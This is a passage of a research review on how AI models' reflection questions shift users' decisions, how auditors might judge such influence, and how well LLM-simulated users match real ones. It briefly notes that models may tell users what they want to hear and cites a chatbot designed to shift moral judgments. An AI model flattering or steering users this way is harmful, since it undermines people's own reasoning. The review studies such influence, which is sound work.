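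The researchers also say that the adaptive assistant preserved each user's style of thinking, while the baseline pushed everyone toward reasoning. Their numbers only partly support this. The two assistants did differ in how much they increased reasoning language. But among people whose first, unaided writing was the most emotional, emotional language fell by 1.14 standard deviations with each assistant. Among those whose writing was the most intuitive, intuitive language fell more with the adaptive assistant (1.86) than with the baseline (1.60). Some of these falls are probably regression to the mean, because people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the next time.

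Tarvirdians and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants to reach a decision, so the trial can't show whether the change in language led to different conclusions. The two assistants also differed in more than wording, since one followed a strategy for choosing topics and took some questions from a script.

One result in Li and colleagues' trial hints at the effect of a single question. In the page arm, everyone had to say what they did not know about the policy, and 41.7 percent admitted a gap in their knowledge. In the assistant arm, where people had the same question on screen but the assistant chose whether to raise it, 21.5 percent did. People in the page arm then rated their understanding of the policy about 0.3 points out of 7 lower than people in the other two arms, and the difference came from those who had admitted a gap. Having to answer a question apparently has a different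 effect from merely seeing it. But this too compares a page with a conversation, and the outcome is how well people thought they understood the policy, not which side they took.

The missing comparison would change only the wording of the questions and keep the model, the system prompt, the topic, the length of the chat and the user's freedom to reply the same. The prepared list in *Reflecti-Mate* contains a suitable pair of questions, one about the external factors that support the decision and one about the external constraints that pose challenges. A researcher could randomly assign users to one of the two questions and then ask how likely they are to go ahead.

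Sample size would be an obstacle for most of these designs. With 50 people per arm, as Rahman and colleagues had, a simple comparison can reliably detect differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. With 64, as in *Reflecti-Mate*, the threshold is about 0.5. Two wordings of a question may well differ by less. Li and colleagues had about 390 people per arm and a rating from before the chat. If that rating correlated at 0.8 with the later one, two arms of this size could detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations.

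An outside auditor could run this version without Google's help, because Li and colleagues used an open model, Gemma 4, and published the whole prompt. The prompt gives "How would this work in practice?" as an example of a good question. A second version of the assistant could use the same prompt with the example changed to "What could go wrong with this in practice?" A pilot would have to confirm that changing the example changes the model's questions.

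## When does a shift in users' conclusions count against the question?

Suppose an auditor ran that experiment and found that people whose assistant asked what could go wrong with a policy ended up more opposed to it than people whose assistant asked how it would work. In an opinion poll the gap would be an error, because a pollster wants to record a view without changing it. A developer writes a reflection question to make people reconsider their views, so the same gap may only mean that both questions made people reconsider.

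### Measuring a view and helping to form one

Many people have no finished view for a pollster to record, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most survey answers reflect whichever thoughts come to mind most easily at the moment, not true attitudes. According to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI systems change what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from such research that asking for someone's preferences is itself an intervention.

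Both kinds of question can therefore change people, but pollsters and developers want different things from them. A pollster whose two wordings give different figures, as Rugg's did, wants to know which figure is closer to what people thought before they were asked. A developer has no such figure to aim at. If a user starts at 50 on the job scale and stays there, the question may have been useless, but if the user finishes at 70, it may have either helped or pushed them.

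The size of a shift doesn't determine whether it counts against the question either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By that definition, a shift of any size may or may not involve manipulation. Kanwal and Tran likewise regard influence on people's preferences as natural and not bad in itself. At least five other criteria could separate welcome shifts from worrying ones.

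### Should interchangeable wordings lead to the same conclusion?

Users don't choose the assistant's wording. If someone resigns after one question but would have stayed after another that the developer thought just as good, an accident of wording helped decide whether they kept their job. Kanwal and Tran cite the best-known example of such an effect, in which Kahneman and Tversky found that people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. Few people would defend choosing a treatment on that basis. In the survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the gaps between prompts with the same meaning averaged 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but only 15 people took part.

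But the two regret questions raise different considerations rather than describing one fact in two ways, and a question that raises a new consideration should be able to change a conclusion. An assistant whose questions never affected anyone's conclusions would pass this test. Kanwal and Tran describe the same weakness in a rule that permits an AI system to act only when the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences a person might have, because a system can always satisfy that rule by doing nothing.

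A developer can meet this objection by applying the standard only to wordings it would be willing to use interchangeably. If it would send either regret question to any user, it can't later claim that one of them was meant to produce the gap. If it prefers "missing", it should explain why before the experiment. But the standard can't show which wording is at fault, because the gap is a difference between the two.

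### Should shifts match those of informed deliberation?

A developer could instead ask what people conclude when they have time, good information and someone to disagree with. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s to answer this about public policy. Organizers poll a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

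In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the results of Deliberative Polls as a yardstick for AI influence. They find it somewhat reassuring if conversations with a model move opinion the way a poll does. This yardstick is attractive because people who disagree about whether opinion on taxes should move left or right may still agree that the poll was a fair way to change it.

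The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls, which ran between 2019 and 2023 and had 2,460 participants in all. The topics were split evenly between US policy, such as tax reform and emission targets, and questions about AI chatbots, such as how human they should seem.

They preregistered their experiment and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one randomly assigned topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which now have successors. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked with the model about travel, since merely using a chatbot might change what people think of chatbots.

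| | US policy topics | Chatbot topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change (0 to 10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| People who said the chat had changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Link between shifts after the chats and shifts in the polls | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| The same link in the control group | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| Change in the spread of opinion (standard deviation) after the chats | +0.11 | +0.10 |

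The third row shows the main result. Across proposals, the average change after the chats was correlated with the average change in the original poll. The correlation also held within groups of people who shared a party or a starting opinion, although the published poll data for the US policy topics could be broken down only by party.

The control group showed no such link, which Hewitt and colleagues take as evidence that discussing the topic caused it. They are probably right, but the control group was a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real link would have been harder to detect. A correlation is also unaffected by any shift that is the same for every proposal. If three proposals moved by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in the polls and by +1, +1.5 and +2 after the chats, the correlation would be perfect, although the first proposal lost support in the polls and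 gained it after the chats. A model that encouraged people to agree with whatever proposal they were discussing could produce this pattern.

The self-reported changes in the second row deserve little weight. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that, when asked how their attitudes have changed, people often report their current attitudes instead.

The six models influenced people similarly. They differed significantly on only one topic, emission targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was not significant after correcting for testing 12 topics. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a simple comparison of two models on one topic could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. People's opinions of the models differed more. They rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most counts, which fits evidence from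 other trials that how much people like an assistant is a poor guide to its influence.

Unlike the polls, the chats didn't bring opinions closer together. Opinions usually converge in a Deliberative Poll, and in the original polls on US policy the spread fell by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chats, the spread grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), and the party gap hardly changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

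*DeliberationBench* evaluates whole conversations rather than individual questions. In the suggested opening message, the user asked to put some questions to the model, and the models had almost no instructions, so they were free to supply facts and arguments. A developer could adapt the method by having the same model ask two groups differently worded questions and checking which group's shifts are closer to the poll's.

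### A poll frames its topic too

Matching a Deliberative Poll is reassuring only if the poll itself didn't push people. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, examined a 2007 poll that brought 367 citizens of 27 European countries to Brussels. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 percent before deliberation to 42 percent afterward. Participants also learned, since the share of correct answers to nine factual questions rose from 39 to 55 percent.

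Barisione sees two possible explanations. People may have heard the better argument, or the event may have presented pensions as a problem that needed this solution. He argues that the official European setting suggested this framing before anyone opened the briefing materials, and that the European Commission had its own policy aims, such as controlling budgets. His method can identify a frame but can't measure its effect, so argument could still account for most of the 24-point shift. An assistant that reproduced the shift would pass the standard whichever explanation is right.

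Other work gives some support to both sides. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, found that Deliberative Poll participants tended to move toward cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values, but their sample was small and left out questions on which opinion hadn't changed. *Deliberative Distortions?* found no routine tendency for groups to become uniform, to polarize or to follow their socially advantaged members across 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls. That is good evidence about what happens within groups, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of a frame that every group shares. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinion in deliberating groups followed the support members expressed, more strongly when they justified it well, so reasons and social influence are hard to separate.

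The organizers also decide which options people choose between. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants deliberate about a predefined set of options. A poll offering only "stay or leave" would not show that a user wanted to work remotely.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, concede much of this in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They say they have to assume that another random sample would have shifted in much the same way, and they acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments. They don't want developers to train models toward a perfect correlation. A correlation near zero or below is the warning sign, and even then the model may have given people information that the poll lacked. Used as a reason to investigate, the standard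 holds up reasonably well against Barisione's objection.

### Should users endorse the change after seeing the other wording?

People care about how their minds change as well as what they end up thinking. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls these concerns "preference-change preferences" and notes that people generally welcome changes they initiate themselves. Showing users the version of the question they didn't get lets them decide whether they still stand by their conclusion. It also answers Cass Sunstein's complaint, cited in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), that manipulation fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

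Kanwal and Tran express a similar idea as a constraint on an AI system:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied the person would be looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

The main objection is that the system helped to produce θ_T, which the formula uses as its standard of judgment. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that after making a choice people often come to value the chosen option more, mostly when their preferences were already weak. A user who has already resigned will probably approve of whichever question came before the resignation. Awareness of the influence doesn't solve this, since people can be manipulated even when they know how someone is doing it.

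The researcher should ask while the offer is still open, and have users answer the other question and mark the scale again, without asking them whether the first question influenced them. Random assignment then provides a check on the endorsements, because it made the "missing" and "losing" groups alike at the start. If the groups still differ by 8 points after both have answered both questions, their approval depends on which question came first.

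### Should the change last?

If a question only brings certain thoughts to the front of a user's mind, its effect should fade as other thoughts return. A conclusion that still holds after a night's sleep and a talk with a partner is more likely to be the user's own. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable, so it is at least reasonable to expect good reflection to produce lasting change.

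But people who are thinking hard may change their minds repeatedly. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that in a Danish Deliberative Poll in 2000 on joining the euro, at least 20 percent of participants changed their minds more than once during the deliberation. Bad influence can also last. A chatbot designed to shift moral judgments still had an effect after two weeks. Even influence that fades within days can matter if the user acts on it first, for example by resigning the next morning.

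The duration of a shift is more useful when the researcher ties it to the user's decision. If the user has to answer the employer in ten days, the shift that remains on the tenth day matters, as does any step the user took before then.

### Does the change bring users closer to the facts?

Whether someone should take a job is not a matter of fact, but the decision depends on beliefs that can be true or false, such as the rent in the new city or how much pension the user would forfeit. Kanwal and Tran therefore separate beliefs from preferences in their model. Someone who turns down an offer after learning the real rent may have the same preferences as before. This standard is the least controversial of the five because nobody argues for leaving users misinformed.

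Judging a question by whether it leaves users better informed can still mislead. If the assistant asks about the new city, a user may look up the salary but not the pension, and so become both better informed and more one-sided. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing a list of facts in advance, with as many favoring staying as leaving, and measuring users' errors on all of them. Even then, a user who gets every figure right still has to decide how much a weekly dinner with friends is worth, and this standard can't assess that decision.

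### Where the standards disagree about the job offer

No Deliberative Poll covers one person's job offer, but a researcher could build a substitute by giving some users both regret questions, checked figures for pay, rent and pension, and conversations with one person who made a similar move and one who stayed. In the "missing" and "losing" arms, half of the users would answer the other question right after the chat. The rest would answer it only after giving a rating one week later, so that the test of endorsement doesn't affect the test of duration.

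The results below are invented. Each group starts at an average of 50, the no-reflection group stays there, and the samples are large enough to ignore chance.

| Standard | Result | "Missing" | "Losing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion from either wording | Users finish at 60 after "missing" and 52 after "losing" | Fails as a pair | Fails as a pair |
| Match with informed deliberation | The informed group finishes at 61 | Passes | Fails |
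| Endorsement | Nine in ten users in each arm keep their conclusion after answering the other question | Passes | Passes |
| Duration | A week later, the averages are 51 and 52 | Fails | Passes |
| Accuracy | Errors about pay, rent and pension shrink only in the "losing" arm | Fails | Passes |

A developer can defend "missing" by citing the informed group, or "losing" by citing the accuracy of its users. Counting how many of the five standards each wording passes would be a mistake, because that treats the standards as equally important, which is itself a judgment about what the question is for. More data wouldn't help either, since the standards disagree here even without chance variation.

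The developer could ask both questions, which several standards favor. Users would then see the alternative from the start and be closer to the informed group's position. Barisione recommends something similar for deliberation, where he wants organizers to introduce competing frames and not just opposing arguments within a single frame. The order of the two questions could still matter, so the developer would need to randomize it and test whether the gap has gone.

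### What an auditor can report without choosing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An auditor who calls a question manipulative because its effect faded has taken a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring both the direction and the size of belief change, and an auditor can do this and more before passing any judgment:

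- the net shift, absolute shift and change in spread for each wording, compared with the no-reflection group
- the gap between the wordings, with its confidence interval
- how far users moved after answering the other question
- where users stood just before the offer expired, and whether they had already acted
- users' errors on the list of facts, separately for those that favor staying and those that favor leaving

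With 565 users in each arm and the earlier planning assumptions, a gap of 8 points would have an interval of about 6 to 10. The auditor should print the gap and its interval beside whatever the developer wrote beforehand about the question's purpose, so that readers can apply the standard they prefer.

An auditor can identify some faults without a standard. For example, if the assistant asks "What will you regret when the offer lapses on Friday?" after the user has said that it lapses in two weeks, the auditor can report that the question contains a false statement and how many users believed it.

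## Do simulated users respond to questions as real users do?

An auditor would need more than 1,500 people with real decisions to make to report all this for a fair sample of 30 pairs of questions, and a bad question could harm some of them. A simulated user, a language model that plays the user, costs very little and has no real decision for a bad question to affect. It can also answer "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" and then answer "What would you regret losing if you left?" with no memory of the first question, which no person can do.

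In several tests, simulated users' answers have shifted in the same direction as people's on average. But simulated users are much worse at matching how far people's answers shift and how much people differ from one another, and they sometimes react to wording that makes no detectable difference to people. An audit can't yet rely on simulated users in place of real ones.

### How do researchers build a simulated user?

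Most researchers start with a persona, a description of a person that they put in the model's prompt. In an example from *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), the persona is a 39-year-old American man with a college education who rates himself 87 on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative) on social issues. The prompt also lists his washing machine and freezer. To simulate someone in the treatment group of an experiment, the researchers added the text that the real participant had read.

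A persona can include a person's past answers, such as how they rated the same issue last week. To simulate a whole conversation, researchers often start with a real one. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of what users in real conversations had wanted. The model pursued each user's goal with an assistant until it signaled that it had finished or the conversation reached a maximum length.

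Fine-tuning, or further training on real users' messages, takes more work. UserLM-8b, a small model built to write like a user, was trained on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

For an audit, simulated users don't have to resemble real ones in every respect. They have to change their conclusions by the right amount when only the wording changes:

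error = (simulated "missing" − simulated "losing") − (real "missing" − real "losing")

Suppose real users finish at 58 on the job scale after the "missing" question and at 52 after the "losing" question. Simulated users who finish at 68 and 62 are 10 points too high both times, but the error in the effect is zero because the gap is still 6 points. Simulated users who finish at 55 after both questions are only 3 points off each time but show no effect. So an auditor can't validate a simulator by checking that its answers look realistic. The spread of the changes has to match too, because a few large shifts may not show in the average.

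### The 2023 test of response biases

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. They altered questions from Pew's surveys in five ways that survey researchers have found to affect people's answers, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid", reversing the order of the options or removing the middle option. They also made three kinds of change that don't affect people's answers, such as typos and swapped letters. Each model answered each question 50 times.

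No model shifted in the human direction for all five biases, and all of them reacted significantly to some of the harmless changes. The largest Llama 2 model came closest, but typos or scrambled letters still changed its answers in three of the five sets of questions. Training on people's ratings of a model's replies, which developers use to make chat assistants more helpful, tended to make models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to typos. How well a model's ordinary answers matched public opinion was a poor predictor of whether it would react to wording as people do.

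Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with general trends from earlier research, not with people answering the same questions. The gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" wordings varies widely from question to question, so a model that showed no gap may sometimes have answered as people would. The models' reactions to typos are stronger evidence against them, since almost nobody changes their opinion because of a typo.

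A model may also vary too little for a wording effect to appear. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, measured the probabilities that a small recent model, Qwen3-4B, gave to each of two answers. The model was almost certain of one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 pairs when it played a survey respondent. A split-ballot experiment on such a model would tend to give 0 or 100 percent where Rugg got 62 and 46. Changing the answer labels also altered some results. Kang tested only one small model, so larger ones may vary more, but an auditor can run the same check on any model whose probabilities are available.

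### 391 people and their simulated copies

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between people and simulated users. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again.

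For each person and topic, six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, received the person's age, occupation, personality scores and starting opinion, along with the same three comments, and predicted the final opinion. The researchers compared each model's predictions with 1,173 real changes of opinion (including no change).

Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, with average errors between −0.06 and 0.07 points, against 0.12 for Llama 3.3. They were less accurate for individuals, with a typical error of 0.64 to 0.90 points per person on a scale with only five steps.

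These results depended on the real starting opinions. When the models had to guess where people began, all six guessed badly, and their final opinions also differed significantly from people's. Demographic and personality details didn't make up for this. Removing them from three models' prompts caused no consistent loss of accuracy, as long as the starting opinion stayed in. For the job question, a description like "a 34-year-old nurse, outgoing and conscientious" is therefore a poor basis for a simulated user. The auditor has to ask real people with job offers where they stand, although collecting a single rating costs much less than running a full experiment.

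Pohl and colleagues found three other differences between people and models:

- Models mostly overstated how many people were neutral and understated how many held extreme opinions.
- Models changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by one step, whereas people more often kept their opinion or moved further.
- Models ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and their rankings had practically no correlation with those of the people they were copying.

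The experiment also tested wording by having half of the participants rate a statement such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and the other half rate its opposite. The researchers reversed the second group's scores so that a higher score always meant more support. Among people, support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points after the comments with the positive statement and by 0.36 with the negative one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated copies, it fell by 0.54 with the positive statement and by 0.05 with the negative one. The gap was similar for Claude Opus 4.6's copies (0.50 against 0.13).

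The study had about 195 people per wording. If their changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the study could have missed a difference between wordings among people smaller than about 0.3 points. It would probably have detected a difference as large as Gemini's. An auditor who relied on Gemini would have reported a wording effect that people didn't show.

### What would these differences do to an audit?

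Simulated users who shift often but only slightly can hide a harmful question and make a harmless one look suspicious. In the invented example below, two pairs of questions have very different effects on real users, but simulated users respond to both pairs in the same way. No user, real or simulated, shifts after the "losing" version of either pair.

| After the "missing" version | Pair A, real users | Pair B, real users | Both pairs, simulated users |
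|---|---|---|---|
| Users who move toward leaving | 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 60 in 100 |
| How far each of them moves | 40 points | – | 5 points |
| Gap in net shift between the wordings | 4 points | 0 points | 3 points |
| Users who move 20 points or more | 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 0 in 100 |

For pair A, the simulation gets the net shift nearly right but misses the 10% of people who moved 40 points, the group most likely to resign. For pair B, it raises a false alarm.

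Low variation among simulated users also makes small gaps look more certain than they are. Suppose the standard deviation of users' changes is 20 points among real users and 6 among simulated ones, with 565 users in each arm. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.2 points for real users and 0.36 for simulated ones. A gap of 1 point would be statistically significant with simulated users but not with real ones. Since the auditor can cheaply add thousands more simulated users, almost any gap can become significant.

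Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because a 2-point gap is 0.1 standard deviations among these real users and 0.33 among the simulated ones. An auditor should report simulated gaps in scale points and never use them to decide how many real users an experiment needs.

The tendency toward neutral is a problem if the model generates the starting opinions. Too many simulated users would begin near 50 on the job scale, and few would be nearly certain to stay or to leave. If undecided people are easier to sway, the simulation would exaggerate how much the wording affects the real population. The auditor could also learn little about whether a question pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

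### Do the same things persuade models and people?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then had eight models play the person who wrote each post and judge whether each reply had changed their view.

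The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, and kappa was between 0.08 and 0.18. GLM-4.7 reported a change of view after about a third of the replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so after about four-fifths. The true share was half, by design. An auditor might therefore conclude that a question changes the view of hardly anyone if they used GLM-4.7, or of nearly everyone if they used Gemini.

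Replies that introduced material not in the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. This matters for reflection questions, which often work by raising something the user hasn't mentioned. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on the models. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so the same result from several models is weaker evidence of how people would respond than it may seem.

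The task was hard, and another person might not have done well at it either. A poster may also have ignored a reply that would have persuaded them, and the models had no information about the poster beyond the post itself. The comparison therefore shows that models can't predict individual changes of mind from a post and a reply, but their averages may still be useful.

Simulated users reproduced averages better in a replication of a survey experiment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each one. Three models then simulated the same people. The labels had a significant effect on the ratings from all three models, as they did on the people's ratings.

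The size of the effect varied widely. The labels accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2, 0.1 percent for Gemma 2 and 16.8 percent for a small version of Llama 3.2. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which depends on how much the ratings vary, because the researchers had set the models to give the same answer every time. GPT-5.2 also came close to people in how far the labels shifted ratings of particular headlines among liberals, moderates and conservatives (a correlation of 0.86).

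This is the best case for simulation among these studies, and other evidence supports it. Hoq and Weninger cite work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments. But it reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, and it often exaggerated the effects. An auditor is looking for an interaction when testing whether a question affects people who lean toward staying differently from those who lean toward leaving. Published experiments may also be easier to reproduce than new ones, because the model's training data may describe them. And a label that calls a headline inaccurate gives people a reason to change their rating, while two versions of a question may differ only in emphasis.

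### Are simulated users too easy to talk to?

In conversations, simulated users also write messages that differ from real ones in ways that could change what the assistant asks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, while six simulators that relied on prompts alone typed between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also made more positive comments about the assistant's replies and revealed more about their relationships, past activities and plans.

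More detailed personas made simulated users' disclosures less like those of real users. When GPT-5.2 played "a human user", its disclosures differed from real users' by 58 on an index where 0 means no difference. With a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, the difference was 91.5. UserLM-8b was closer to real users on most measures, with 90 words per conversation and 22.7 on the disclosure index, but some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which its developers had used to train it.

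When an assistant asks about regret, a real user might type "my friends I guess", while a simulated user is more likely to write a paragraph about the friends, a sister and a plan to buy a house. The longer answer gives the assistant more to ask about, so the simulated conversation could contain follow-up questions that real users rarely see.

Simulated users also seem easier to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers in 165 customer service tasks. The simulators tended to give all their details at once, express little uncertainty and carry on politely when the assistant made a mistake. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the assistant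 were too high by 18 percent of the scale.

The real customers in that study were paid to pursue an assigned goal, so the study couldn't test whether simulated users lose interest as real ones do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this with records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding).

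The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of their messages, while simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5 percent. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made it less keen overall, but too reluctant when it played customers who had eventually bought.

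An experiment on reflection questions could miss dropout for the same reason. Simulated users might answer thoughtfully to the end, so the auditor would not learn that the "losing" question drives some real users away.

### Do simulated users push back?

Users sometimes resist a question instead of leaving. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked for WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators wrote the user's next message in the same conversations. A language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, meaning that it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

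| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The figures for real users and Luna come from 1,777 conversations and those for Sol from about 1,800, but the Claude models wrote replies in only about 195. With so few conversations, Haiku's difference of 6.4 points is compatible with the difference among real users. Luna's difference is too small to be compatible with it, falling short by 8 to 17 points (95 percent interval).

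Luna's average pushback rate is closer to real users' than Sonnet's is, but Sonnet better reproduces the effect of a challenge. An auditor who chose between them by average rate would pick Luna and then find no difference between an assistant that challenged people and one that agreed with them. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its average closer to real users' but didn't make it respond to the challenge.

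Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21 percent of the time when a language model judged the assistant correct and 49 percent of the time when the model judged the assistant wrong. Real users pushed back 19 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant agreed with the user's mistaken claim. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, corrected it.

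Reflection questions seldom contain a factual error, so a simulator that mostly reacts to errors might accept questions that a real user would resent. However, Huang's measurements are less certain than they appear in the table. After a challenge, about a fifth of Luna's messages complained that the assistant had misread the request, and some of these complaints were really disagreements. Counting these as disagreement would reduce Luna's shortfall to between 5 and 8 points, and counting every complaint about misreading would remove it. The conversations with challenges also differed from those with endorsements in topic and length, because nobody had assigned challenges and endorsements at random.

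### Does the question change who the simulated user is?

Even a simulator that writes and decides like a real person could give the wrong answer about the effect of a question's wording. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that an experiment on simulated users is closer to an observational study than to a randomized experiment, even though the researcher controls which version each simulated user gets.

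A real person's history is fixed before the experiment starts. A simulated user's prompt gives only a few facts, and the model infers the rest from everything it has read so far, including the question. Lin and colleagues describe a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, and as someone who rarely exercises if the coach talks about physical activity in general terms. If the man is happier with the less technical coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have played someone who is easier to please.

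The same could happen with the job offer. People are more likely to ask a friend "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" if the friend sounds restless, and "What would you regret losing if you left?" if the friend has strong ties to the place. A model trained on human conversations may have learned this pattern. If so, the "missing" question would lead it to play a restless person, even if both prompts described the same nurse.

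Let a be the question, x the type of person and Y the conclusion. For people who fit the same persona, the averages in a real and a simulated experiment are:

real: E[Y | a] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x)

simulated: E[Y | a] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a)

P(x) is the share of people in the experiment who are of type x. Random assignment makes this share the same in both arms, apart from chance. P(x | a) is the share of type x among the users the model simulates after reading question a, and it can differ between the arms.

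Suppose half of the real people who fit the nurse's description are restless and finish at 70 on the job scale, while the other half are rooted and finish at 40, whichever question they get. Both arms average 55, so the wording has no effect. If the model plays a restless nurse 70 percent of the time after the "missing" question and 30 percent of the time after the "losing" question, the averages are 61 and 49. The auditor would report a 12-point effect that came entirely from the change in the mix of nurses the model played. A change in the mix can also hide a real effect if it shifts the averages in the opposite direction.

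Lin and colleagues suggest detecting this with a negative control outcome, a fact about the user that the question couldn't have changed. After the chat, the auditor could ask the simulated nurse whether she has children. If 30 percent say yes in the "missing" arm and 55 percent in the "losing" arm, the arms contain different people. The researchers measure the difference like this:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer | "missing") − P(answer | "losing")|

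Here the total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The TVD is rarely exactly zero, because even two random samples from the same population differ a little.

The tests used models from four families, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. In one test, simulated people answered opinion poll questions after a leading statement. In two others, they asked for a book or film recommendation from an assistant that had been told to be either positive or negative about a particular title. In most cases, the simulated people's answers about their race, citizenship, party and political views differed between experimental conditions, though the size of the difference varied widely.

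Race and citizenship are much better controls than political views. A leading statement might also make a real person describe their politics differently, so a change in political views doesn't prove that the model is playing someone else.

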